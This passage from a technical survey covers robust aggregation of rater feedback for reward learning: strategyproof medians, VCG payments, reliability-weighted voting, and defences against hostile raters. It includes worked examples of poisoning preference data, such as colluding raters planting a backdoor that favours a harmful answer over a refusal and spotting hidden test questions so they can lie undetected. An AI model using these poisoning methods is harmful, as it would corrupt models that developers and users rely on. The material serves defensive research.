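A reward function usually has many weights, and the simplest way to extend the median is to take it for each weight separately. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for a single rater who wants the result as close as possible to their own weights. It does not protect against groups of colluding raters, and it can produce a result that nobody wants.

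*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters who want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These could be raters who want all the weight on accuracy, brevity and politeness respectively. For each feature, two of the three raters want a weight of 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). A reward function with these weights gives every answer the same score.

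No rater can improve this result alone, but two can do so together. If the first two both report (½, ½, 0), that point becomes the median. Each of their distances from the result falls from 1 to 0.71, while the third rater's rises from 1 to 1.22.

The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the reports, is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) here and gives each feature some weight. Each rater again pulls with a force of 1, but now toward their own report. The result is always a weighted average of the reports.

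The geometric median is not strategyproof. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, point out that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the median unchanged, so a rater gains nothing by simply exaggerating. However, a rater can gain by changing the direction in which their report pulls the median. In one example by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, an honest report leaves the result about 1.15 times as far from the rater's target as the best lie does. They proved that this ratio has no upper limit across all possible sets of reports.

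A strategic rater gains most when the other raters disagree strongly about one feature and hardly at all about the rest. The same force then moves the result further along the disputed feature than along the others, so the rater does best by overstating their position on it and neglecting the other features. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised than the raters' real preferences, which increases the gain from misreporting.

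A colluding minority can move the geometric median only a limited distance, whereas a single rater can move an average anywhere. With very many raters whose reports follow a smooth distribution, the gain from lying is also limited, and the limit is lower when disagreement is similar in all directions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the features to weaken raters' pull along disputed ones, but finding the right scale remains an open problem.

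With only two features, the coordinate-wise median loses less. Goel and Hann-Caruthers showed that, for an odd number of voters, its total distance from the voters is at most 41% above the smallest possible total (a factor of √2). With three voters, the limit is 12%. No other deterministic, strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike has a better worst case.

### What one strategic rater can do

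Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who want to influence the trained model, not just the estimated rewards. They examined a method that fits a reward function to each rater's labels and then chooses the model with the highest total reward, and proved that one strategic rater can destroy almost all of the method's value, however many honest raters there are.

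The proof uses a feature that no rater cares about. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about humour, also with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 for humour, 0.995 for formatting, which is the feature no rater cares about, and 0 for accuracy. If all the raters report honestly, the totals are 9.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

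The eleventh rater now pretends to care only about formatting, with a weight of 10, by choosing the better-formatted answer almost every time. B's reported total rises to 9.95, just above A's, so the model gives B. The eleventh rater gains 0.1, and the raters' real total falls from 9.9 to 0.1. The lie would not affect a coordinate-wise median, because ten of the 11 reported weights for formatting are 0.

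A method that maximises the reward of the least satisfied rater can also be manipulated. In a smaller example with two raters, one raises their reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending to dislike a feature they are indifferent to.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes can be strategyproof on all preferences only if one voter always decides.

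Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. An eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Choosing this compromise gives a total value of 9.9, but following any one rater gives only about 1, even if that rater is chosen at random. This is a worst case, and the loss is much smaller when raters largely agree.

### The pessimistic median

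To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a set of reward weights to each rater's labels and calculates a margin of error around them. It then finds every coordinate-wise median possible within those margins and chooses the model whose worst result across these medians is best.

Two assumptions matter most. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. With unlimited data, only the sign of each median weight matters, and for an odd number of raters with non-zero weights this is the majority sign, so the algorithm becomes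 a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature.

The second assumption often fails for written answers. More detail usually means less brevity, so a rater who wants brevity might gain by pretending to dislike detail.

With limited data, errors in the fitted weights can flip a sign, so honest labeling is only approximately optimal for a rater. The possible gain from lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater, so halving the gain takes four times as many labels. The gain also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover every model that training could produce.

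The bound on the algorithm's loss of total reward has two terms. With d features, k raters and n labels per rater, the first is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as k grows. The second is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows with k, so keeping it constant when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many labels from each rater.

The result that the algorithm approaches the best possible model depends on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights is close to their average. This is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones, so the result needs roughly symmetric preferences, much as the sign estimator does. In the earlier example of 90 nearly indifferent raters and ten with a strong preference the other way, the median and the average have opposite signs, and adding raters in the same proportions would not bring them closer. The limit on the gain from lying doesn't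 depend on this lemma.

### Paying for honesty

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the loss their participation causes others.

Suppose three groups share a model that can be either formal or casual. The formal version is worth $6 to the first group, and the casual version is worth $4 to the second and $1 to the third, so formal wins by $6 to $5. If the third group claims the casual version is worth $3 to it, casual wins by $7 to $6. The third group must then pay $2, which is $1 more than the casual version is worth to it, because the other groups get $4 of value instead of the $6 they would have had without it.

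*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that jointly fine-tune a language model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members, and the provider maximises the total reward while keeping the new model close to the original. Without payments, a group that gives every possible answer some value, but does not value them all equally, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. With suitable VCG payments, each group does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the other groups do.

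In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) calculate such payments from pairwise comparisons, so participants don't have to put a price on anything. The most a participant can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons each participant answers. They tested the method on simulated electricity markets, not on language models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also designs VCG-style charges for raters.

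These schemes suit companies that buy a shared service better than they suit raters who expect to be paid for their labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods that pay people for subjective answers when no correct answer is known. One of these, Bayesian truth serum, pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

VCG payments also fail against collusion. If the second and third groups in the example both claim that the casual version is worth $10, it wins by 20 to 6. Neither group pays anything, because the casual version would still have won by 10 to 6 if either group had been absent. One person with two accounts could do the same.

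### Limiting a group's gain by its size

*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an axiom, population-bounded robustness, that limits the effect of lying without trying to remove the incentive to lie. The axiom applies to each group of raters with the same favourite answer. It limits, in proportion to the group's share of all raters, how often the trained model can give that answer after the group misreports its other preferences. RLHF violates the axiom if training always picks the highest-scoring answer, because a small lie can then make the model always give an answer it would otherwise never give.

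The method uses pooled comparisons, without rater identities. For each answer, it finds the rival that does best against it and records the share u of raters who prefer the answer to that rival. This u is an upper bound on the share of raters whose favourite is that answer. The model then gives each answer with probability proportional to its u. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the model gives the first 60% of the time.

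The method guarantees that a group with a share w of the raters can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2 by lying. For a group with 10% of the raters, this gives a loose limit of 55%. A tighter limit, u/(u + 1 − w), gives 10% for the same group if nobody else supports its answer.

Kim and colleagues tested manipulation on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group at a time lied as effectively as it could, the probability of its favourite film rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points under RLHF. Under a version of the new method that slightly favours widely supported films, it rose by 0.09 points. The original version's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. They also trained a language model with the method but did not test manipulation there.

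Proportional representation is a poor defence against adversarial raters because it gives them a share of the output too. If 5% of raters favour a harmful answer and everyone else favours a safe one, the original method gives the harmful answer 5% of the time, while a majority vote would never give it.

### A median for items that few people have scored

A plain median protects an item only if enough honest raters have scored it. If one hostile rater scores an item that nobody else has looked at, the median is whatever that rater reports. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a median that limits every voter's effect on every item, including these. Their quadratically regularized median is the value z that minimises

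z² / (2L) + the sum of |z − score| over everyone who scored the item

The first term acts like a spring that pulls z back to 0 with a force of z/L, while each voter still pulls with a force of 1. The result is therefore z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z), unless z comes to rest on somebody's score. Adding or removing one voter changes the result by at most L, so F hostile voters can change it by at most F × L.

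The table uses L = 0.1. Every honest rater gives the item a score of 2, and five hostile raters give it −1,000.

| Honest raters | Regularized median, no attack | Regularized median, five attackers | Plain median, five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1,000 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1,000 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The attackers never move the regularized median by more than 0.5, but regularization also keeps items with few honest scores close to 0, even without an attack. With 20 honest raters, the plain median resists the attack better.

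The rule sets the same limit for every rater, so the developer doesn't have to distinguish dissent from attack. It is also strategyproof on a single item for raters who want the result close to their own score, for the same reason as the plain median.

Such a limit is a natural defense against backdoors, since only attackers score answers to prompts that contain the secret trigger. Suppose each rater can move an answer's score by at most L = 0.01, and ten attackers give a harmful answer the highest possible score and a refusal the lowest. The harmful answer gets 0.1 and the refusal gets −0.1, so the attackers still decide which ranks higher, but the gap is only 0.2. If the developer trains the model with β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of the harmful answer over the refusal by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Odds of 1 to 10,000 would become about 1 to 1,350. With a thousand attackers, the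 gap would be 20, which would make the harmful answer almost certain. The protection therefore depends on the number of attackers, L and β.

### Mehestan and Tournesol

Voters also use scales differently. One person's 6 out of 10 may mean the same as another's 9, and a voter who has only seen good items may give the worst of them a low score. Allouah and colleagues designed an algorithm called Mehestan to put everyone's scores on a common scale before combining them.

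Mehestan first rescales each voter's scores to the range 0 to 1. It then compares pairs of voters on the items both have scored, to estimate how much to stretch and shift each voter's scale. It combines these estimates using an average that cuts off extreme values and limits each voter's influence. Finally, it takes the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

Suppose four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter scores the first three items −3, −2 and 0, and another scores the last three 0, 4 and 6. After the first step, the first voter's scores are 0, ⅓ and 1, and the second's are 0, ⅔ and 1. The voters now disagree by ⅓ on both items they share. Raising the second voter's scores by ⅓ removes the disagreement and gives 0, ⅓, 1 and 4/3 for the four items, which have the same relative spacing as the true scores.

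Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan limits each voter's effect on every final score to L. They also proved that it recovers preferences shared by all voters if every two voters have scored some pair of items in common, giving the two items different scores, and if each item has enough voters. The sufficient number is

(8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest non-zero gap)²

For the four items above, with L = 0.1, this is 80 × 4² = 1,280 voters per item. The experiments needed far fewer, but the formula shows that a stricter limit on each voter requires more participation.

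The experiments used simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Half of the voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Without attackers, Mehestan came close to the true scores once voters had scored enough items, while a plain median did not. When the data were very sparse, a simpler method that only rescaled each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 did better, because Mehestan had too few voters to compare.

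When there were attackers, a limit of L = 0.1 helped considerably, and Mehestan without a limit did badly. The attackers all scored every item and submitted identical sets of random scores, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the items. The attackers did not choose their scores to do the most damage, so the test provides little evidence about a skilled attack.

The guarantee covers only preferences that every voter shares. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can both limit each voter's influence in this way and always recover the preferences of a majority of active voters. If they are right, a developer with sparse scores must choose between limiting every rater's influence and guaranteeing that the majority's view prevails. They also leave open whether Mehestan is strategyproof, since a voter might gain by distorting the scale that Mehestan estimates for other voters.

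Tournesol, an open platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to guide its recommendations, uses the Mehestan algorithm to combine their judgments. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, one of the algorithm's designers, works with the association behind the platform. Mehestan's worst-case computing time grows with the square of the number of voters times the square of the number of items. Allouah and colleagues suggest updating the scales only occasionally, assuming they change slowly.

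The limit L applies to each account, not each person, so with L = 0.1, someone with 100 fake accounts could move a video's score by up to 10.

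## Estimating which raters to trust

A majority vote counts every rater equally, including raters who are usually wrong. A developer who knows which rater gave each label can instead estimate each rater's reliability and give reliable raters more weight. Without an answer key, the developer has to estimate reliability from how often raters agree with one another.

### What agreement reveals

Suppose that raters make independent errors and that answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Let a rater's edge be 2p − 1, where p is that rater's chance of being right. The edge is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. For any two raters,

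agreement rate − disagreement rate = (edge of the first) × (edge of the second)

The agreement rates among three raters are enough to find each rater's edge. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of rater 1's edge. Rater 1 therefore has an edge of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time. The same calculation shows that rater 2 is right 80% of the time and rater 3 is right 60% of the time.

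However, −0.8 also squares to 0.64. Raters who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The developer can't tell from agreement alone whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong, so they must either assume that most raters beat chance or use information from outside the labels.

### The Dawid–Skene method

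The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It alternates between estimating the correct labels from the raters' current weights and estimating each rater's accuracy from the current labels. The full model gives each rater two accuracies, one for each possible correct answer, but the example below uses only one accuracy per rater.

Suppose five raters label the same ten comparisons. Raters A and B are always right. Raters C, D and E are each wrong four times. All three are wrong on the tenth comparison, but their other errors never overlap. A majority vote gets the first nine labels right and the tenth wrong, by three votes to two.

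| Raters | Agreement with the majority | Weight per rater | Final estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 2.20 | 100% |
| C, D and E | 70% | 0.85 | 60% |

A rater with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A rater with 10% accuracy would get a weight of −2.20, so each of their votes would count for the opposite answer. On the tenth comparison, A and B now have a combined weight of 4.39 against 2.54 for the other three, so the label changes to the correct one. The method treats this label as 86% likely at first, re-estimates the accuracies, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

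The method can fail badly when raters' errors are not independent. Suppose five honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and one attacker controls two more accounts that give identical random labels. The majority label matches the two accounts 72% of the time and each honest rater 70% of the time. The accounts therefore get slightly more weight in the next round, which makes the estimated labels match them more closely. Eventually the method rates the two accounts as always right and the honest raters as guessing. The final labels are right 50% of the time, compared with 75% for a plain majority vote among the seven. If the honest raters were right 90% of the time, the method would correctly favour them.

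### Spectral weights

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to find all the edges at once. The developer makes a table with a row and a column for each rater and enters the covariance of each pair's labels, which here equals agreement minus disagreement. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of the two raters' edges. The table's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table, is therefore proportional to the edges. The developer uses these numbers as weights in a vote, and the method needs no starting guess.

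Parisi and colleagues also analysed a hostile group whose members all try to report the same false labels. If those labels are unrelated to the truth, the table contains two separate patterns, and the method follows the stronger one. A pattern's strength is the sum of its members' squared edges, where a hostile member's edge measures how closely they follow the false labels. In the example with seven raters, the honest group has a strength of 5 × 0.4² = 0.8 and the two identical accounts have a strength of 2, so the method follows the accounts. If the honest raters were 90% accurate, their group would have a strength of 3.2 and the method would follow them instead.

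If every hostile rater follows the target exactly, the honest pattern is stronger only when

α / (1 − α) < (2p − 1)²

The weighted vote tolerates 20% hostile raters at p = 0.75 and 39% at p = 0.9. A plain vote in a very large panel tolerates 33% and 44%, so weighting makes the result easier to attack in these cases. The developer can remove identical accounts, but accounts that differ from the target on 5% of comparisons still have a squared edge of 0.81 each.

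The simulations by Parisi and colleagues were more favourable to weighting. They used 600 questions and 100 simulated raters, with honest accuracies spread between 30% and 80%. When a hostile group made up 20% of the raters, the spectral vote was nearly perfect, while the majority vote was far from it. At 33%, the spectral vote was still significantly more accurate than the majority vote. The hostile raters must have followed their target loosely, because 33 exact followers would have a strength of 33, compared with about 6 for the 67 honest raters.

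*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied spectral weights to preference training for simulated robots. The researchers simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%, and had every rater label every comparison. Spectral weights gave more accurate labels than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and the error rate usually fell by no more than four percentage points. The improvement was larger when the raters differed more in accuracy. In a crowd of 15 where the error rate fell by about four points, robots trained on the weighted labels performed better on all three tasks than robots trained on majority-vote labels. In a crowd where the two methods were about equally accurate, the robots' performance was also similar.

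Chhan and colleagues tested a minority with a different goal, though not a hostile one. Eleven raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the spectral weights separated the two groups, with a dividing line near zero. Later the robot could do both, and the two groups usually favoured the same answer, so the weights no longer separated them. A hostile group would be equally hard to find on comparisons where its goal and the honest raters' goal favour the same answer. Even when the weights do separate two groups, they can't show whether the smaller one is hostile or sincere.

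### Signed trust

Dawid–Skene and spectral weights need raters whose comparisons overlap. TriTrust-PBRL, a method by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, can work when each comparison has only one label, because all raters' labels train the same reward model. It gives each rater a trust value t and learns these values together with the reward model. The chance that the rater prefers A is σ(t × d), where d is the reward difference, so the loss for a label s is

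−log σ(s × t × d)

When t = 1, this is the ordinary logistic loss, and when t = 0, the label has no effect on the reward. When t = −1, the label is reversed in training, so a consistently hostile rater still supplies useful information. For example, if d = 1, a false label from a rater with t = −1 raises d by 0.27, the same amount as a true label from a fully trusted rater.

The slope of the loss with respect to trust is

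−s × d × (1 − σ(s × t × d))

Training moves t in the opposite direction, so trust rises when a label agrees with the current reward model and falls when it disagrees. Suppose d = 2 and the rater starts at t = 0. An agreeing label pushes trust up by 1 and a disagreeing one pushes it down by 1, so random labels leave it unchanged on average. At t = 1, an agreeing label pushes trust up by 0.24 and a disagreeing one pushes it down by 1.76, so random labels move it back towards zero. A rater who always contradicts the model ends up with negative trust.

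To stabilise training, Hosseini and colleagues also limit each trust value and divide it by the largest one, so that at least one rater always has full influence. They then reduce the weight of raters with trust near zero. In one test with two random raters among five, performance stalled at about 550 points without this extra weighting and reached about 950 with it.

### Why reversing everything fits equally well

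The trust update compares each label with the reward model, but the model was trained on the same labels. If the developer reverses the sign of every reward and every trust value, the product t × d stays the same on every comparison, so the reversed solution predicts every label with the same probability as the original. However, it treats honest raters as hostile and ranks bad answers above good ones.

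Hosseini and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this reversal is the only ambiguity that matters. The logistic function gives a different probability for every input, so two solutions that fit equally well must have the same t × d for every label. For any one rater, the second solution's reward differences must then be a fixed multiple of the first's. If two raters judged the same comparison, and its two answers have different rewards, both raters must have the same multiple. When such shared comparisons link all the raters, one multiple applies to everyone. If the largest absolute trust value is fixed at 1, that multiple can only be +1 or −1. The two solutions can also differ by a constant added to every reward, but this doesn't affect any comparison.

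Which of the two directions training takes depends on how it starts. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all trust values equal. The first step therefore gives every rater the same influence, as in ordinary training, and the larger group, reliable or hostile, sets the direction. Later steps reinforce that direction by raising trust in raters who agree with it.

They tested this on simulated comparisons in which no two raters judged the same pair. A run counted as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

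| Raters | Correct direction, rewards start at zero | Correct direction, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |
| 10 raters, more reliable than hostile | about 99% on average | about 57% on average |

The last row covers every mixture of ten raters in which reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones. Random raters had little effect, so three reliable raters could often prevail over two hostile ones even if the other five guessed. With equal numbers of reliable and hostile raters, the direction was close to random.

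The hostile raters in these tests reversed their own noisy judgments, and a plain vote already tolerates any share of such raters below one half. Signed trust therefore improves accuracy more than it raises the share of hostile raters that can be tolerated. In the earlier panel of nine raters with p = 0.75, three of them hostile, correctly reversing the hostile raters' labels would raise accuracy from 73% to 95%.

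The researchers then trained simulated robots with four raters, one of them hostile. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Ordinary preference training stayed near zero, and the best competing method reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 points, and the best competing method scored 570. The competing methods did not use rater identities, which put them at a disadvantage. The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of lying.

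On a walking task with five raters, a hostile rater was sometimes more useful than a random one. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one hostile one, the robot scored 533 points after 500 comparisons. Replacing the hostile rater with a third random one reduced the score to 263. A version of Dawid–Skene that used the same reward network learned more slowly than signed trust and levelled off at about 850 points, compared with 950.

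All of these raters were simulated, and none of the tests used a language model. Hosseini and colleagues cite two 2026 methods for language models, RE-PO and RGPO, which also estimate raters' reliability and use it to adjust training.

### Raters who lie selectively

A rater who always lies is the easiest kind to detect. Hosseini and colleagues also simulated a hostile rater who lied on a random 25% or 50% of comparisons. Training still found the right direction in every run, but the trust assigned to that rater settled near zero or slightly above, so the method mostly ignored the rater's labels instead of reversing them.

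An attacker can do better by choosing which comparisons to lie about. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on Dawid–Skene. It searches for labels that change as many results as possible while keeping the hostile raters' estimated accuracy high. The hostile raters agree with everyone else where they can't change the outcome and lie where the vote is close. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the honest raters' labels and the aggregation method.

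Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time, while hostile raters, who know the correct answers, label 95% of comparisons correctly and lie on the other 5%. If these accuracies are estimated correctly, an honest rater gets a weight of 1.39 and a hostile one 2.94. On a targeted comparison, two hostile raters have a combined weight of 5.89 and outvote four honest raters, who have 5.55, though they would lose a plain vote 4–2. Lying on 5% of comparisons can be enough for an attack, since some of the attacks described earlier needed to corrupt less than 1% of the data.

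Signed trust has the same weakness because it gives each rater a single value for all topics. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that hostile raters behave consistently. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, allow some raters to cooperate and to depart from the Dawid–Skene model in any way. They look for these raters by examining how pairs of raters' labels vary together, and test the approach on synthetic and real data. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the raters to collude perfectly and to have different error rates on different tasks. The remaining raters must make errors independently, at a rate that doesn't vary by task. Their algorithm estimates every rater's error rate, and the estimates approach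 the true values as the data grow.

Even with an accurate estimate of a rater's error rate, we can't tell which of the rater's labels are false. In the example above, the weights were based on the raters' true accuracies, and the hostile pair won because of those weights.

### Recognizing test questions

Developers can also check raters by mixing in comparisons with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes choosing these questions for language-model preference data from comparisons where the preferred answer is highly certain. This makes the test fair to raters, but an attacker who lies only on close comparisons would pass it.

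Test questions are expensive to write, so developers reuse them. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) points out that raters can compare their tasks, work out which ones are tests, and answer truthfully only on those. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that identifies likely tests automatically. Each colluding rater installs a browser plug-in that turns every task into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server groups similar fingerprints, counts how often each task appears, and flags the unusually frequent ones as likely tests. Because it matches similar tasks as well as identical ones, small changes to the wording don't hide a test question.

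Suppose 1,000 raters label 10,000 ordinary comparisons, with three raters on each, and each rater also answers three of 100 test questions. A group of 100 colluding raters sees each test question three times on average and each ordinary comparison 0.3 times. Any question that four of them have seen must be a test, because ordinary comparisons have only three raters. The group can therefore identify about 35 of the 100 tests with certainty, and many of the others would look suspicious.

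Checco and colleagues tested their system on data from a real crowdsourcing platform. Raters who used the system spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. Those raters were not trying to damage the data, but a hostile group could use the same flags to decide where it is safe to lie.

### What a few trusted labels buy

A developer who labels some comparisons personally can tell whether a reward model is reversed without assuming that most raters are reliable. If the model ranks 75% of comparisons correctly when it is not reversed and 25% when it is, nine of these labels are enough to pick the right direction 95% of the time.

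Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that trusted ratings can make it possible to learn from a crowd in which most raters are hostile. In their setting, raters score items from 0 to 1, and a manager wants to select the best items. The reliable raters make independent errors and broadly agree with the manager about which items are better. The others know how the reliable raters behave and can collude.

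The manager's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are a minority. Hostile raters could imitate the reliable ones exactly, but with the items shuffled. Without the manager's ratings, there would then be two or more equally consistent groups and no way to tell which was honest.

The method depends on reliable raters agreeing with one another. If they make up a share h of the crowd, there can be at most 1/h separate groups as large as theirs. Two raters may have rated no items in common, so the algorithm first estimates which items each rater would place in the top share. It looks for estimates that best match the observed ratings while keeping the number of distinct patterns among raters low. Every rater gets the same number of top places, so a hostile rater can't gain influence by praising half of all items. The algorithm then scores each rater's estimated choices against the manager's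 ratings and combines the choices of the best-scoring share h of raters.

Let q be the share of items the manager wants to keep and ε the acceptable loss in average quality. With as many raters as items, the method succeeds with 99% probability if

ratings per rater ≥ C₁ / (q × h³ × ε⁴)

manager's ratings ≥ C₂ × log(1 / (h × q × ε)) / (q × ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. The paper gives no value for the constants C₁ and C₂, but one step of the proof requires at least 192 × log(2 / (h × δ)) / (q × ε²) ratings from the manager, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. (The paper omits q from this line, but the lemma behind it includes q.)

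These bounds require many labels in practice. A developer could apply the method to preference data by treating each comparison as an item, with a quality of 1 if the first answer is better and 0 otherwise. If the order of the answers is random, q is one half. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable and the developer accepts ε = 0.2, so about 80% of the final labels are right. With δ = 0.01, that one step requires about 60,000 labels from the developer. Each rater would need to provide about 19,500 labels multiplied by the unknown C₁. Halving ε multiplies the developer's work by at least four and the raters' by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the raters' requirement is higher than necessary, but show that the developer's is close to the minimum when h is no larger than q.

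The manager rates randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished, so raters have no test questions to recognize. Rare lies can still go undetected. If a rater lied on five of 100 labels and a developer checks ten of them, the check finds 0.5 lies on average, while an honest rater with 80% accuracy would fail two of the ten checks on average. The guarantee also permits an average loss of ε, and a backdoor that needs false labels on only 0.5% of comparisons is well within that limit.

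Using trusted labels also favors the developer's preferences. If honest raters disagree, the method selects the group whose ratings are closest to the trusted labels and treats the rest as unreliable. That suits a developer who wants raters to apply the developer's own standards, but not one who wants them to represent the public.

When honest data may be a minority, list-decodable learning returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. Choosing between them is a separate step. For example, if 30% of raters are honest, hostile raters can form two more groups of the same size, each with its own consistent preferences. The algorithm would then return at least three candidate reward models, one for each group.

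Choosing the best candidate from a short list can take very few trusted labels. On a comparison where two candidates disagree, the developer's label agrees with exactly one of them. If it agrees with the better candidate 80% of the time, a majority of nine labels picks that candidate 98% of the time. Finding the best of three takes two such votes, or 18 labels, and succeeds at least 96% of the time. Collecting enough labels from each rater to separate the groups takes more work.

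Steinhardt and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the method would perform in preference training. Chhan and colleagues tested a related idea on 150 simulated raters, 110 with one goal and 40 with another. They sorted the raters into two groups by their spectral weights and estimated a separate set of labels for each group. The estimated labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. They did not train a reward model on either set, and every rater had labelled every comparison, which is rare in data for language models.
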